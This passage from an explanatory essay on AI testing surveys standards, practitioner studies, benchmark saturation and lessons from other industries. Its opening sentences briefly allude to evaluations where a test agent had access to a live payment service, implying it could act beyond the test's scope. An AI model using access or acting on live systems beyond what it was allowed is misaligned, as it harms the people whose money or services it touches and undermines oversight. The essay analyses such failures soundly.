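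Outside testers ran both of the evaluations OpenAI described, so independence doesn't guarantee a safe test environment. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, isolates and monitors them, and decides when to stop them. The shop can start more simply, by never giving a test agent the password to the live payment service.

### AI testing standards and their status

The international standards for AI testing build on the disputed 29119 series. In 2020, ISO published ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI-based systems. As a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. ISO registered a revision in 2022, but its description matches an early description of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which appears to have taken its place.

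In November 2025, ISO published 42119-2, which contains requirements and guidance for applying the 29119 series to AI systems (ISO, 2025). A team identifies the risks of its system and chooses tests to suit them. A team testing the refund agent would run many tests of the identity check, because the agent could pay strangers. According to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), 42119-2 was the first part of the 42119 series to appear. ISO lists part 3, on verification and validation analysis, as a draft.

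| Document | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Published in 2020 | Guidance on testing AI-based systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published in November 2025 | Requirements and guidance for risk-based testing of AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft | Verification and validation analysis of AI systems |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Draft as of 2024 | Voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models |
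| ISTQB AI testing syllabus | Current version dated 2026 | Knowledge that a tester needs for an exam |

These documents have different purposes. NIST's draft is for organisations that manage the risks of powerful models. In 2024, METR commented on the draft and asked for more guidance on how to bring out a model's full abilities during testing and how to make safeguards robust. ISTQB's syllabus is used to certify people, and a person's certificate is not evidence that any particular product works.

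A company can follow a risk-based standard and still set its own pass mark too low. The audits under SB 315 could have a similar weakness. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, they can establish whether the developer followed its rules, but not whether those rules were strict enough.

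## Why AI testing has lagged behind software testing

ISO published requirements for testing AI systems only in November 2025, 46 years after the first edition of Myers's book. The delay is partly because products built on large language models have been common for only a few years. Three other possible explanations are that AI systems are harder to test, that their developers neglect methods that would work, and that tests become obsolete before anyone can improve them. All three could be true, but they need different remedies. Research may produce better ways to judge an open-ended reply, but it won't help a team that has no time to write a test for the $100 limit.

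### Whether AI systems are too different

The argument from difficulty has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mature testing requires a specification, an oracle, repeatable behaviour, parts that testers can examine separately, and a product that stays the same after the test.
2. AI systems lack all five.
3. AI testing therefore can't mature by copying software testing.

Premise 1 is too strong because testers have worked for decades on programs that lacked one or more of these things. Premise 2 is truer of a model by itself than of a finished product such as the refund agent.

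Few programs have had a complete specification. Nobody can list everything people will do with a spreadsheet, but its makers can define what its SUM function returns. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of generative AI often leave its uses open on purpose. Evaluators then struggle to say what they are measuring and fall back on vague targets such as "general intelligence". A product has a narrower purpose than the model inside it. The shop's refund policy fits on a page, and the shop could resolve the policy's known gaps in an afternoon.

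Scientific programmers and compiler developers have long worked without an oracle, meaning a way to know the correct output in advance. Compiler testers can instead use differential testing, in which they compile the same randomly generated programs with several compilers and compare the results. A right answer exists in both fields, even if nobody knows it beforehand, but some AI output may have no right answer. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One of them had tested a chatbot that seemed fine to its developers but patronising to a young Black woman who tried it, and neither side had made a mistake.

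Developers may also have to wait to find out whether an AI system worked correctly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an insurance agent whose developers learn about errors through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Coding agents are an exception, because a compiler and a test suite can check their work quickly.

Distributed systems, which run on several computers, were hard to test repeatably long before AI, because messages between the computers can arrive in a different order each time. Engineers can often force an order, or record the messages and replay them. Huo and colleagues list other older techniques that could suit agents, such as property-based testing, which checks rules that every output must satisfy, and methods for analysing programs that make random choices. The new difficulty is that the shop can't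 remove the cause of the variation, because it rents its model, and a model's replies can vary even at temperature 0. Mocks make the rest of the agent repeatable, but Kohl and colleagues have only case studies to show that mocks improve development, and they acknowledge that a quantitative comparison is missing.

Distributed systems can also fail in ways that no single part explains. This problem is worse in agents because their parts communicate in ordinary language, which has no fixed format to check. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, and report that even leading models are poor at finding the step responsible. A team also can't predict a product's quality from its model alone. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial agents on 94 tasks from real companies. The model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4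 out of 100 in the agent Claude Code and 53.5 in the agent Codex.

Some of this trouble comes from missing records. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a research system in which a lead agent delegated searches to other agents. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Without a record of what the system had done, the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, poorly chosen sources or a failed tool. If the refund shop saved the passages that its search step retrieved, anyone reading a wrongful refusal could quickly see that the search had returned last year's policy.

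AI products are harder to keep stable than ordinary software because a new model can change every reply. Ordinary products also depend on web browsers and other companies' services, which change without warning, but a browser update usually affects only a few features. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that kept old models running beside the new ones because an upgrade could break its agent. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved those products. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build coding agents, lists unstable updates and unreliable evaluation signals among six main challenges. The unreliable signals are surprising because code is one of the easiest kinds of AI output to check.

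Most of what is new in each case is in the model, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* argues that even there, uncertainty makes systematic observation more necessary. Difficulty can explain why nobody has a good test for "be helpful", but not why a repository has no test that fails when somebody deletes the approval step.

### Evidence of neglect

Difficulty doesn't fully explain why AI testing has lagged, because even routine checks have often been neglected. Xiong and colleagues found many bugs in the poorly tested, ordinary code around the models in popular agents, and ordinary review has turned up many errors in leading benchmarks.

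*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work such as banking and law, shows that a review can be simple and does not require solving the oracle problem. Experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, or 20% of the benchmark, taking 1.37 hours per task. This revealed a minor problem in the instructions, marking scheme or accompanying data of 10% of the tasks. The benchmark's makers then applied the corrections to the remaining tasks.

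Some of the evidence points to causes other than neglect. Hasan and colleagues found that agent developers concentrate their unit tests on predictable parts, and Dai and colleagues found that most checks cover basic functions and limits on risky actions. Developers who didn't care about testing probably wouldn't favor what is easiest to test so consistently. The bugs in agents show that their developers could have done more with methods they already had, but not that they are more careless than other programmers.

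### What practitioners say about their testing

According to surveys and interviews, AI testing involves a good deal of improvisation. The table includes van der Maden and colleagues' summary of a study by Nahar and colleagues of teams at Microsoft.

| Study | Who took part | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviews and 332 survey responses at Microsoft | Manual testing took 76.6% of the effort, and 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms |
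| Lu and colleagues | 27 companies with AI products | In 70.4%, developers tested as a side task, and 25.9% had no explicit criteria |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 case studies, and a survey question that 31 people with deployed agents answered | 75% of the cases had no benchmark, and 74% of the 31 relied on people to check outputs |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviews | 12 people judged their products by informal "vibe checks", and 17 had trouble turning results into improvements |

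Most of these samples are small, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. Their data and those of van der Maden and colleagues were collected in 2025, so habits may have changed since. The studies also lack a comparison group of ordinary software teams, many of which would probably admit to some improvising too. Still, the Microsoft figures are evidence that this way of working isn't limited to poor start-ups.

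Interviewees cite fast releases as one cause. One told van der Maden and colleagues what happens when an evaluation finds a problem late: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Deadlines limit testing in all kinds of software, so they can't explain much of the gap unless the pressure is worse in AI. It may be, because a developer can build a convincing demonstration in an afternoon with a prompt and a rented model, and a manager who sees it may think the product is nearly finished.

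Running tests has become more expensive. Weidinger and colleagues compare older language benchmarks, which a researcher could run on a laptop in a few hours, with HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. Labour can cost even more. Teams in regulated fields told Pan and colleagues that they had spent months collecting and labelling data. These costs may explain why a team runs 50 live conversations instead of 680, but not why it lacks exact tests of its code, which cost almost nothing to run.

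Leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores, which rewards developers for scoring high. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies also quote these scores in their marketing and use them when deciding on a release. A developer therefore gains little from writing a test that her own model will fail. This incentive probably matters most at the companies that train models. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed product builders, some of whom consulted leaderboards when choosing a model. None ran a large benchmark suite on their own product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless".

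Research habits may have more influence. Researchers usually want a score to compare with other scores, while testers want to know whether a requirement holds. In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, cited by van der Maden and colleagues, 77% of people working on text-generating systems evaluated them mainly to report results in papers. Most were academics, and the survey predates the chatbot boom, but the same attitude appears in companies. One interviewee's team measured "groundedness", meaning how well the customer's documents support a product's answers. She asked whether the company would withdraw the product if it scored badly, and nobody answered, so no score could count as a failure.

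Few people seem to know both fields well. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* describes software engineering researchers who treat a model as a component and ask whether it works correctly, and AI researchers who look for privacy leaks, bias and weaknesses an attacker could use. The team that measured groundedness had a similar split: its designers and product managers had been discussing the experience of using the product, while its AI engineers meant something else. The team settled on groundedness because it was the idea people rejected least. A lack of people who know both fields is a plausible cause of poor testing, but none of these surveys counted how many practitioners have training in both.

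### Whether informal testing is neglect

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks, in which somebody tries the product and judges it by feel, are a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a sign of neglect, because people notice qualities that metrics miss. They note that a five-person start-up and a large enterprise described similar struggles, which suggests that the technology is responsible. But we would also expect similar struggles if the whole industry had picked up the same habits.

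Human judgement belongs in AI testing, much as exploratory testing belongs in software testing, but people who judge by feel can still keep records. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, put the replies in a spreadsheet and marked each out of ten for whether it sounded like a real person. The marks were subjective, but she could repeat the exercise with another prompt and compare the results. Only six of the 19 interviewees described writing down their methods for later use.

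Another interviewee used a method from safety engineering. His team listed what must not happen, turned each hazard into a requirement and linked every test to a requirement, so when a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had broken. Their success shows that the method can work for a product that contains a language model, though one case doesn't prove that it would suit every team.

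Some teams also test less because they have deliberately limited what their agents can do alone. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 case studies used mostly fixed workflows. An agent that only suggests refunds for a clerk to approve needs less testing than one that issues them itself, as long as the clerk reads the suggestions.

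### How much checking a short-lived test can repay

Programmers can improve a test suite for ordinary software over many years by adding cases and repairing old ones. AI benchmarks often don't last that long. When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

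The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 in between. This makes little difference to the trend, because even if all 19 had been impossible, leaving them out would have raised the 5% only to about 8%. The timing of the correction matters more. It came in June 2026, after 11 months of use, and the repaired version then lasted about three months.

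A team deciding how much to spend on checking a benchmark has to consider how long the benchmark will be useful afterwards. For *APEX-Agents*, redoing all 480 tasks at 1.37 hours each would take about 660 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost about $100,000, and redoing a fifth of the tasks would cost about $20,000. Suppose that errors in a benchmark of this size cost its users $10,000 a month in bad decisions, and that a full check would prevent all of this loss, while checking a fifth of the tasks would prevent half of it because many errors recur across tasks.

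| Months of use after the check | Gain or loss from checking everything | Gain or loss from checking one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | +$40,000 | +$50,000 |
| 6 | −$40,000 | +$10,000 |
| 3 | −$70,000 | −$5,000 |

On these assumptions, a benchmark's short life is a good reason to check only a sample, and to do so before publication, but it doesn't justify skipping the check. A full check could still be worthwhile if the benchmark informs decisions about dangerous abilities.

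Tests can also remain useful after saturation, contrary to the argument from short lives. A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking models, but in ordinary software it is normal for a test suite to pass completely. A correct version of `next_date` passes all eight of its comparisons every time, and programmers keep those comparisons as regression tests. The shop's tasks for day 30 and day 31 would remain useful in the same way after every leading model had learned to pass them.

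When a benchmark saturates, a team can reuse much of its equipment for the next one, including the evaluation harness and the method of testing graders, so the work of checking that equipment isn't lost. Weidinger and colleagues criticize the field more broadly for quickly building benchmarks that will soon be obsolete, whereas mature sciences refine their instruments over time.

### Other fields as models for AI testing

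Perhaps AI developers should learn from fields other than software. Weidinger and colleagues, who include researchers at universities and at AI companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, want an "evaluation science" that draws on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They conclude from these fields that the AI field should measure what happens in real use, keep refining its measures, and build institutions that can do this work.

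Drug makers test in stages before release and then watch for side effects the trials didn't predict. After COVID-19 vaccination began, reports to a US database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Software testers also collect bug reports, but a medical database covers many providers and records who was harmed as well as what failed. AI evaluators have paid little attention to users. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and AI systems interact.

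The history of car safety shows how a measure can improve. The industry first blamed accidents on drivers. Later, regulators and engineers began to judge the "crashworthiness" of the car itself, and in Europe they also considered the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The shop might likewise start by counting wrongful payments, then realise it should also count customers who give up after a confusing refusal. Institutions mattered too. A US government agency set standards for cars, kept measuring them and prompted the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

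Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) drew on eight case studies by outside experts. Four of the fields (civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals) have strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more flexible, and their tests may be used to reveal risks rather than mainly to trigger penalties. In genome editing and nanoscience, experts found it hard to set a limit on risk before knowing how people would use the technology. The experts also warned that early choices about how to regulate a field are hard to reverse, and that heavy testing of drugs before release may lead to less monitoring afterwards.

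Microsoft has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells AI products, its Office of Responsible AI ran the project, and the white paper includes recommendations to policymakers. Flexible rules that depend on each use would probably suit a seller of general-purpose AI better than a strict test before every release. However, Microsoft published the case studies separately under their authors' names, so readers can check whether its summary is fair. The finding about genome editing also fits the refund agent, since nobody could have chosen a limit of one wrongful payment in 10,000 without knowing that the model would handle refunds.

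Each field does some things that software testing doesn't, and the reverse is also true.

| Field | What it adds | What software testing does better |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | A comparison group, and reports of harm after release | Repeating a whole suite within minutes of a change |
| Car safety | A public standard that widens as people learn about new kinds of harm | Tracing a failure to a line of code and fixing it |
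| Bank stress tests | A view of how a whole organisation would cope with a severe scenario | Trying thousands of small cases, including both sides of every limit |
| Genome editing | Judgements of risk that depend on the use | An exact requirement that a computer can check |

The comparison with drugs is weakest for products that change quickly. A drug stays the same throughout a trial that may take years, but the shop may edit its prompt every week, so it would never finish such a trial. It could still use a comparison group by giving the new version of the agent to a random half of its customers and the old version to the rest. Many of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues already run such experiments, which developers call A/B tests. Unlike unit tests, A/B tests can measure whether customers are better off, but they expose real customers to any serious defect that earlier tests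 missed.

Engineers also combine these approaches. An aircraft maker flies the finished aeroplane before selling it, and its programmers still have to run MC/DC tests on the most critical software.
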